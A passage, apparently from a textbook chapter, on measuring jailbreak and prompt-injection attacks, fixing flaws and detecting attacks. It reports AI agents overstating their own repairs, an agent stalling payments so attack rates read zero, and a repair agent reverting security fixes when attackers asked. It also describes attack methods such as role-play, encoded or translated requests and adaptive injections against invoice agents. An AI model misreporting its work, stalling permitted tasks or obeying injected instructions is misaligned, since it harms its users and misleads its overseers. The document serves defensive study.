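which is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% for A and 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% for B. B is better for someone who needs correct answers. A is better for someone who only wants a screenshot of an embarrassing reply, because the reply doesn't have to be right.

Retries widen the difference. If attempts are independent and the attacker stops at the first answer, a second try raises B's success rate to 84% and its useful share to about 80%. A's success rate rises to 99%, but its useful share rises only to about 40%, because trying again can get past a refusal but doesn't correct a wrong answer. The tax matters less to an attacker who can easily check answers, for example by running code, and can keep asking until one works.

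Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models, at least within one family. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement in larger Llama models. The results may differ partly because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

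They recommend that developers arguing that a model is safe not assume that jailbreaks will make its answers worse. When the average loss in performance is as low as 7.7%, the success rate alone is also a fairly good guide to how useful a jailbreak is. This may not hold for longer work, since a preliminary test of a few jailbreaks on an agentic task found an average loss of 40%.

### How the judge and the settings change the result

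A success rate also depends on who or what decides that an attack succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied eight jailbreaks to three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and had three automated judges score the replies. The first, a keyword judge, counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave each reply a risk score. The third, a language model, checked whether each reply was a refusal and rated how specific and convincing it was.

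One of the jailbreaks translates the request into a less widely spoken language. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword judge, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model, so it ranked first or last among the eight jailbreaks depending on the judge. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But the language model wasn't always the strictest judge. For an attack that wraps the request in a story, it counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none.

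Changing the number of attempts reversed another ranking. On the model Vicuna, the storytelling attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five replies, storytelling rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. This comparison still isn't quite equal, because the rewording attack also makes the model write and check each new version. Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun the full experiment or check the judges against independent human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the judges' disagreement over the translation attack is too large to ignore.

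Most attacks also have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of an attack on Mistral-7B, using 100 harmful requests. The attack teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests and the average version on about 16%, but at least one version worked for every request. With a different attack, the best of nine versions succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on about 40%, while three versions together succeeded on 88%.

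Which figure is right depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows the best version can expect 81%, one who picks a version at random 16%, and one who is willing to try all 36 can expect 100%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing all of these, as well as how far the average falls below the best:

(best − average) / best.

This measure is 0.80 for the 36 versions, but it depends on which versions the researchers include. Fifteen of them never worked, and leaving those out would raise the average to 27% and lower the measure to 0.66. The 100% may also be partly due to the number of tries, since repeating one version 36 times would probably have succeeded on some extra requests too.

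### Success against the attacker's budget

A tester can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting the success rate against the number of tries. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

When *p* is 1%, 90 tries give a chance of about 60%.

Looking at only one point on such a curve can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an attack on system X has a 2% chance of working on each try, whatever the task, while system Y always fails on 10% of tasks and never on the others. After one try, X looks five times as safe as Y. After six tries, X is worse, and after 100 the attacker has succeeded on about 87% of X's tasks but only 10% of Y's. A company should prefer X if it can block a sender after three bad invoices, and Y otherwise.

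The ranking of real agents can also change when attackers can revise their attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed prompt injections and then with an attacker who could revise them over up to 64 attempts per task. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. With revision, the rate rose to 65.23% for GPT-5.5 but 30.66% for Sonnet 5. The highest rate among the other agents was 95.41%.

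The number of attempts allowed varies from test to test. The developers' report on *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model for personal devices, describes a test that stops the attacker after six rounds, so its results cannot be compared with rates from 64 attempts. Both tests let the attacker refine an injection after seeing it fail. The thief who sends invoices sees only whether money arrives, and would probably need more tries to learn as much. If the curve shows dollars instead of tries, the company can also see whether an attack would cost more than it brings in.

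Repeating a request can be enough to get a model to comply, without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, using the same wording each time. With a single try, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 tries, the keyword judge found a success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. One researcher, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

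More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies would report a success on 63% of requests after 100 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A curve that extends to many tries therefore needs a more accurate judge than a single-try test.

### One score or several

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because researchers compare rates that measure different things or measure them badly. People choosing between models still need to compare them, and a shared benchmark is a reasonable way to do so. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open models the same 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in jailbroken form, and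 used the same automated judge throughout. On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark also grades each model relative to a fixed reference model.

The MLCommons team acknowledges many of the criticisms of attack success rates but still uses them because they are common and easy to interpret. It compares each rate with the rate for plain requests, which distinguishes models that a jailbreak weakened from models that were already unsafe. A buyer who has time to check only one figure per model is better off with the MLCommons figure than with eight developers' own success rates.

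Results varied widely around the average, depending on the model, the subject of the request and the type of attack. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. For violent crime, unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, but for sexual content they fell slightly. Role-play attacks got unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12–15% for attacks that encoded the request or made small changes to it.

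The size of the judge's error is also unclear. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have reported at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, even if all were safe, rather than 18.65%. It must have flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, but how much smaller is unknown, so the 18.65% has no reliable margin of error. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say readers should not treat the rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

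The benchmark's severity scores are more informative than its total. For most categories, it scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on how much practical help it gives. A 2 on either makes the reply unsafe. The published rates combine the two scores, although a company worried about embarrassing screenshots needs the first and one worried about weapons needs the second.

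Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to settings separately, along with a curve of success against the number of tries. For jailbreaks A and B, this would mean stating how often the model answered, how much harm the answers could do, what the attacker spent, and how much the results changed with the settings. A buyer could combine these figures into one score, weighted for its own risks, but could not recover the separate figures from a published total.

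### Hijacking an agent and disrupting its work

An agent under attack has a task from its user as well as one from the attacker, so the tester needs two results from every run. For the invoice agent, there are four possibilities:

| | Agent pays the supplier | Agent does not pay the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the thief | Theft that may go unnoticed for weeks | Theft that the supplier's complaint soon exposes |
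| Agent does not pay the thief | No harm | Disruption, which suits the saboteur |

*PIPETTE* (2026) explains that blocking the attacker is not enough, because an agent that stops work as soon as it notices an injection prevents the theft but leaves the user's task unfinished. WASP, a test of web agents that the MLCommons team describes, makes a related distinction between diverting an agent from its task and completing the attacker's goal. An attack that diverts the agent without getting it to make a fraudulent payment fails if the attacker wanted the money, but succeeds if the attacker wanted to disrupt the task.

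Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, score the attack and the user's task independently in 90 cases where the attacker tampers with the user's own task. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the official record allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim that would justify $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher amount has done what the attacker wanted while appearing to do its job. The results for four of the setups, averaged over five models, are:

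| Defence | Attack succeeds | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| Removing suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Taking details such as amounts and recipients only from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

The last defence, CaMeL, is easily the best if judged by attack success alone. But with CaMeL in place, the system completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, which leaves little for a saboteur to disrupt. This result may be partly due to how Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their tasks, since they had to write its rules themselves.

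Without a defence, attacks reduced the share of completed tasks from 95.3% to 83.7%. This drop is a rough measure of disruption, but it also includes some hijackings, since an agent that pays the wrong refund has also failed its user. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording what an attack was designed to do separately from what happened. For example, an injection might tell an agent to send a report to its user's boss as usual and a copy to an outsider. If the agent becomes confused and sends only the copy, a tester who looks only at the outcome could mistake the intended covert theft for sabotage.

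A completed task is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) found that the attack had succeeded in 24.2% to 53.6% of the runs in which the agent finished the user's task, depending on the agent and model.

Models can also differ more in one kind of failure than in another. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) separates injections meant to cause an incorrect result from those meant to cause a harmful one. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, injections got an incorrect result from GPT-5.6 Sol within three tries in 32.4% of cases and a harmful one in 5.7%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 7.5% and 2.8%. The two models are fairly similar if only the harmful actions in the test matter, but a company worried about wrong entries in its ledger has good reason to prefer Opus 5.

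### Signs that a test measured the wrong thing

An attack success rate of zero is as suspect as one of 100%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. In the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions because the user's request was vague, so it had little chance to make a fraudulent payment. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and should act without asking for clarification. Running the same tasks without an attack reveals this kind of inaction, because an agent that avoids acting fails those too. It also shows whether the agent would have taken the supposedly harmful action anyway, and *On Task, Off Track* excludes such cases from its count.

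A success rate of zero can also mean that the attacks are too familiar. Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all of them. They then had another model rewrite each attack to fit the topic of the user's task, take effect only under a stated condition, and change the details of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 new versions succeeded. Forty cases are too few for a precise rate, but enough to show that the original result was weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack.

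Another warning sign is a model doing better under attack than without it. The three MLCommons models with this result may have recognised the jailbreaks, but they may also have misunderstood the altered requests, or the judge may have misunderstood their replies. A tester could check by putting harmless questions into the same format. If the model can't answer those either, its failure to answer harmful ones isn't evidence that it resists the attack.

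## Fixing the flaw and checking the fix

After a test exposes a flaw, the engineer has to reproduce it, decide how urgent it is, repair it, check that legitimate use still works, attack the repaired system and deploy the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software and found more than 10,000 serious ones in a month. According to Anthropic, progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

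### Reproducing the flaw

Reproducing a flaw means triggering it again under controlled conditions. This shows whether the report is right and gives the engineer an exploit to test the repair against. Reproduction can take a long time. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from 40 flaws in open-source software for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. The original reports often left out steps, and preparing a program and its tests took up to tens of hours.

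A report can also be right about a flaw but wrong about how serious it is. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating.

Prompt injections are harder to reproduce because a model may respond differently each time. If an injection works on the invoice agent 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work. The engineer needs the exact attachment, the agent's instructions and the model version, and has to run the test many times before dismissing the report.

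### Deciding what to fix first

Engineers often rank flaws by technical severity, such as how much control an exploit would give over a computer. But attackers use very few of the flaws they could. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the flaws that became public with those that attackers exploited. Researchers had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

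Google's risk ratings considerably narrow down which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that high-risk flaws made up about 3% of disclosures but 75 of the 141 flaws that attackers exploited. If the 3% held throughout the period, attackers used roughly 4% of the high-risk flaws and 0.1% of the rest. The ratings may predict attacks less well than these figures suggest, since Google could have raised some of them after seeing an attack.

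The 0.23% will probably rise, because attackers had only days to use the flaws disclosed in late August. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation. But for 23% of exploited flaws, attacks had begun by the day of publication.

VulnCheck also counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that researchers had found with AI. It considers that rate, 1.3%, close to the overall rate of 1.4%. But the overall rate is a poor match for the 1.3%, and for Google's 0.23%, because VulnCheck divided the number of flaws that attackers newly exploited in the half-year, including some more than four years old, by the number newly published. Only about 200 flaws, less than 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 published, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. Flaws found with AI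 could therefore be riskier than average, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

AI-found flaws may be riskier than others. Half of those that Google identified let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of other flaws. Help Net Security reports that Google attributes much of this to researchers using AI to examine important software. An AI agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access products. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

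An engineer can combine the chance of an attack with the damage and the work involved:

priority = (chance of attack × damage) / hours needed for the fix.

Suppose a flaw in the invoice system would let someone take over the whole server, but only two trusted administrators can reach it. With a 0.1% chance of an attack this year, $1 million of damage and 50 hours of repair work, its priority is $20 an hour. A second flaw lets the agent accept new bank details from an attachment. It looks less severe, but many thieves would like to use it. With a 20% chance of an attack, $56,000 of damage and ten hours of repair work, its priority is $1,120 an hour.

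These estimates can change suddenly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises fixing some flaws within three days, depending on factors such as known attacks, exposure to the internet and how easily an attacker could automate the exploit.

### Adding a missing check

One of the BountyBench flaws was in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Any user who knew the ID of another organisation's project could delete that project. Lunary checked that the user had logged in, but not that the project belonged to the user's organisation.

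The faulty line deleted the project with a given number from the database. In a successful repair, an AI agent added one condition so that the line deleted the project only if it also belonged to the organisation of the person asking. The agent changed nothing else in the program.

To check such a repair, Zhang and colleagues restart the program with the new code and run two kinds of test. The first confirms that the server is healthy and that people can still log in, register and manage their own projects. The second runs the original exploit, which now has to fail. Both are necessary because a repair that disabled deletion for everyone would stop the exploit but make the product worse. The tests can still miss problems, since people wrote them by hand and may not have thought of every legitimate use or every attack.

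In their 2025 results, the best AI agent at each of the three main tasks found a new flaw in 12.5% of cases, exploited a known one in 67.5% and repaired a known one in 90%, with up to three attempts. No single agent led in all three. The tools around the model made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when it ran in the company's coding program, but 35% in a simpler setup that gave it only a command line.

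The results of Project Glasswing show that the low score for finding flaws is long out of date. The high score for repair is harder to interpret, because a repair only had to stop the exploit the researchers supplied.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared attack and repair on 209 known memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Each AI system received the same information about the crash for both tasks. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the exploit, and a repair passed if the program still compiled and those signs disappeared.

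| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the only model that did better at repair than at attack, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. It repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but exploited 40 fewer, so it looks stronger in defence mostly because its attacks were weaker. The results also depend on the type of flaw. In 20 cases where a program used memory it had already released, Opus 4.7 exploited every flaw but repaired only 11.

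The standard for repair was lenient, since a patch could pass without any check that the program still did its job. The researchers did make this check when they also studied five pieces of software with flaws whose solutions were not public. The AI systems scored higher at repair in two and higher at attack in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair.

These scores give partial credit under different rules for each task, so they cannot be used to measure how much harder repair is than attack. The researchers also chose software they knew well and models that had done well on earlier security tests. The results still show that a single average can hide flaws that a model can exploit but not repair, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

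An agent's own account of its repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. In 12 cases with the nonpublic software, an agent reported a complete repair and the researchers had a score to compare with its report. Nine of those repairs scored below full marks. One patch stopped the attacks and passed the agent's own tests but broke something else in the program.

### Attacking again after the repair

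In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues looked at what happened after a defender had stopped the original exploit. They examined 524 intervals in which nobody changed the software between tests, and at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of them (about 18%).

This does not mean that 18% of finished repairs fail, because some intervals captured work in progress and many came from the same sessions. The share also depends on how many other exploits the researchers tried, so a more thorough search could have raised it.

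They also let an attacking agent respond to the defender's changes. The attacker could read the patch and usually had the original exploit. It won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But the attacker also won whenever the patch broke the program or kept it from compiling, so some of these wins required no new exploit. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, and confirmed in one that the attacker had read a working patch and found a way around it. The changed software also carried over from one round to the next, so the defender could have lost several rounds because of a single bad repair.

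The 115 wins are therefore good evidence that these agents rarely produced a repair that met every requirement, but they don't reliably show how often attackers get round sound patches. In practice, this means testing a fix against more than the exploit in the original report. For Lunary, an engineer would try to delete another organisation's project by a different route, then check whether the functions for renaming or copying projects lack the same condition. For the invoice agent, the engineer would reword the injection, move it to another part of the document and give a simulated attacker a realistic number of tries.

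### Weaknesses that a model has learned

Lunary's flaw was in one line of code, but a model that obeys a hidden instruction has no single faulty line to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the same numbers help it follow legitimate instructions. To change them, a developer has to train the model further and then check what else changed.

Adversarial training is the best-known way to do this. The developer attacks the current model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct responses, trains the model and repeats the process. For an image classifier, the goal is to choose the model's numbers *θ* so as to minimise

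average of max *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* in Δ.

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is a change the attacker makes, Δ is the set of changes the developer plans for, and *L* measures the model's error. The attacker picks the change in Δ that makes the error largest, and the developer trains the model to keep that error as small as possible. The guarantee covers only the changes in Δ, and it depends on the search for the worst change, which in practice is always incomplete.

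Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured both the benefit and the cost on CIFAR-10, the image test with ten categories. One of their attacks changes an image in a single step, and a stronger one takes several smaller steps. Accuracy for their larger model was:

| Training | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
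|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the single-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the multi-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

The second model looks almost perfect when tested only with the attack used in its training, but it fails completely against the stronger one. The third is much more robust, but its accuracy on ordinary images is 7.9 percentage points lower. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it does better than the ordinary model only when multi-step attacks make up more than 14.5% of inputs. If a mistake on an attack is ten times as harmful as any other, 1.7% is enough.

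Go seemed a good place to do better, because its rules are fixed and the programs are far stronger than people. Researchers had still found an attack that reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest. The attacker let KataGo form a circular group of stones and then surrounded it, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three fixes. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had trained it on positions from such attacks. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

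The training helped against attacks the programs had already seen. But newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first version, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same circular trap, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trap but were still vulnerable to others.

Language models have a similar problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, some of which involved training the model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. GPT-5.5's results in the browser tests described earlier follow the same pattern.

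Adversarial training can still be worthwhile because it may force an attacker to develop a new method. The time and money this takes upfront may be enough to deter a thief who expects a small gain, but are less likely to stop a saboteur with plenty of time or a government with plenty of money. Engineers should therefore treat retraining as a way to make a weakness harder to exploit, and test the new model with attacks that were not used in its training.

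### Taking away the permission

The engineer can also leave the weakness in place and make it worthless to the attacker, for example by restricting the invoice agent to paying approved accounts. In the formula for the attacker's expected gain, the chance of success stays the same while the amount taken falls to zero.

Different attackers need different permissions. An agent that can add entries to the ledger but not alter old ones is less useful to a saboteur, and one that can't send email outside the company is less useful to a competitor looking for prices. The engineer can list the permissions each attacker would need and remove those the agent doesn't need. This works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

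The restriction makes the system less convenient to use. If the company takes on 15 new suppliers a month and an employee needs ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals take only two and a half hours a month. Stricter rules can be far more disruptive. Under the CaMeL defence described earlier, agents failed most of their ordinary tasks.

Some risk always remains, because the agent needs permissions to do its job. An injection could still make it pay a real supplier twice or miss a deadline, and a dishonest employee could get a false account approved. A daily limit on payments reduces losses from injections, and requiring two people to approve each new account makes it harder to get a false one approved.

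### From a report to an installed fix

Much of the world's software depends on open-source programs, and the people who maintain them are often volunteers. Anthropic has been using its models to look for flaws in this software and report them. Its public dashboard shows how the numbers fall at each stage. The figures from Anthropic (2026) are for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
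| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. Some of the reports that skipped the review may be false alarms, which need no patch, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing.

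Another explanation for the backlog is that developers had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws. Researchers customarily give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a report sent in late October was still recent in November. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low number of patches in May, but it explains less of the November backlog. Anthropic's May update implies that it had already reported at least 1,480 flaws. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, more than half of the flaws would still have had no known patch over five months later.

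The main difficulty seems to be a shortage of people. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster, since they don't first have to get a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

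So far, the backlog has led to few known attacks. By the middle of 2026, VulnCheck had identified 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing and found evidence that attackers had used one of them. This is reassuring only about the published flaws. Hundreds of unpatched ones were still secret, and an attacker with a similar model could find them independently.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it, and publishing one can help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google's researchers think that most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from flaws that were already public, and that AI may have made this comparison easier. Organisations that update slowly therefore become easier targets after the fix appears. Until they install it, they can restrict access to the affected system and monitor it closely.

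An update may also come too late to keep an attacker out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) quotes Charles Carmakal, of the security company Mandiant, on flaws in Citrix's NetScaler products that attackers were already using. He advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the patch, because the patch alone might not remove someone who had already got in.

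### When a hurried fix causes the outage

By 13 November 2026, the number of flaws disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. Organisations installing this many patches have less time to test each one, and a bad patch can cause the same damage as sabotage.

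Some officials blamed the rush for a series of outages that month. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, cites Senator Mark Warner, who thought organisations were applying urgent fixes faster than their systems could handle. Anne Neuberger, a former US national security official, said she suspected multiple patches had caused an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA).

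The evidence linking outages to security fixes is much stronger in some cases than in others. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, directly attributed the NSA outage to patches for the programming language PHP, after which some systems did not restart properly. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan Chase a software bug, and neither connected its problem to a security patch. The outages are a reason to test fixes more carefully, but they do not measure how much damage security fixes cause.

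Whether to test a patch for longer depends on what the delay costs. Suppose an attack would cost a company $500,000 and has a 0.1% chance of happening on any given day without the patch. Waiting three days to test the patch then costs $1,500 on average. If testing reduces the chance of a $200,000 outage from 2% to 0.5%, it saves $3,000 on average, so the company should wait. Once attackers start using the flaw, the daily chance of an attack might rise to 5%. A three-day delay would then cost about $75,000, and the company should install the patch at once or disconnect the system.

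It can often do something in between, such as installing the patch on a few computers first and keeping a tested way to restore the old version. For the invoice agent, a retrained model could process a tenth of the invoices while the old one handles the rest. The company would compare their mistakes before switching completely.

### Bug reports written by attackers

Automated repair could reduce the backlog, but attackers can trick an AI system that changes code in response to bug reports, just as they can trick an agent that reads invoices. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested this on private copies of five well-known Python projects. They wrote 51 malicious reports with the help of a language model and gave them to SWE-agent, a leading repair system at the time, running Claude Sonnet 4.

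The system produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen of these only wasted time or computing power, while the other 33 made the software or its testing system less secure. In 14 reports, the attacker complained about an earlier security fix, and the system undid the fix 13 times. A security fix is supposed to reject some input that the program used to accept, so the behaviour described in such a report may be real, and reproducing it gives little protection.

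Ordinary tests did not catch most of the bad patches either, as 35 of the 51 caused no additional test failures. The best single filter flagged 47% of the reports before the repair began, and an automated code reviewer made relevant security comments on 58% of the patches afterwards. Using both would have stopped about 69%, but only if a person read and acted on the reviewer's comments, including those marked as low confidence.

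The attacker also spends far less than the defender. Each malicious report cost about $0.0003 to write, while each attempted repair cost an average of $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much. The best filter missed half of the attacks, but it is still worth the money because checking a report cost less than a third of a cent. That filter wrongly flagged three of 100 genuine reports. Another flagged 34, which would create too much work for most projects.

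Przymus and colleagues tested only one repair system, and newer ones may be harder to fool. They found that an experienced person could recognise most of the malicious reports after a closer look, although some were difficult. They recommend running automated repair in an isolated environment with as few privileges as possible, and having people review its patches. A project could also forbid the system to change login code or reverse a security fix without a maintainer's approval, so that a convincing report would not be enough to reopen an old flaw.

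## Detecting the attack and responding in time

Fixes are often slow or incomplete, so engineers also need to detect attacks early enough to limit the loss.

### What a detector observes, and what happens next

A detector for the invoice agent could check each invoice for text that resembles an instruction, and could also look for suspicious sequences, such as 40 invoices from a new sender within an hour. Other detectors check the agent's actions, such as whether it changed a supplier's bank details without an employee's request, or compare each payment with what the company usually pays. A thief can keep rewording a hidden instruction, but still needs a payment to go to an account the thief controls. Checks on actions and payments can therefore catch a theft even when it uses a new kind of injection. They are less useful against a competitor who only wants to read prices.

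*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) separates signature detection, which looks for known kinds of attack, from anomaly detection, which flags anything unusual. Signature detection misses new attacks, and its signatures need frequent updates. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat harmful activity as normal.

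Most detectors produce a score, and the system responds when the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator. It might block the request, hold a payment, ask a person to review the case, or pass the question to a weaker model. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The response can also give the attacker information, which is one reason Facebook sometimes waits before acting against a spammer.

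### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's AI system handles one million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate sessions. It raises 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so just under 1% of its alerts are real.

People often overlook how rare attacks are and assume that an alert from such a detector is almost certainly right. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy. If *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

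chance that an alert is real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that same rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if it caught every intrusion with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, just 2% would be real.

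The traffic figures are assumptions, and Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

A test with too many attacks can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors that monitor AI agents' actions on a set of runs, 8.1% of which include misbehaviour. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so 60% of its alerts were real. A simpler detector caught 86% of the harmful runs but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts were real. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic rate, but if only one run in 10,000 were harmful, about one in 590 of the language model's alerts would be real.

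Some researchers avoid the problem by using a measure that does not depend on how common attacks are. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tests models that check coding agents' actions, subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate. This makes it easier to compare results from different test sets, but two detectors with the same score can raise very different numbers of false alarms. A detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 10% false alarm rate scores 0.89, as does one that catches 89.1% with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In the million sessions, the first would raise about 100,000 false alarms and the second about 1,000.

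### When an alert is worth a review

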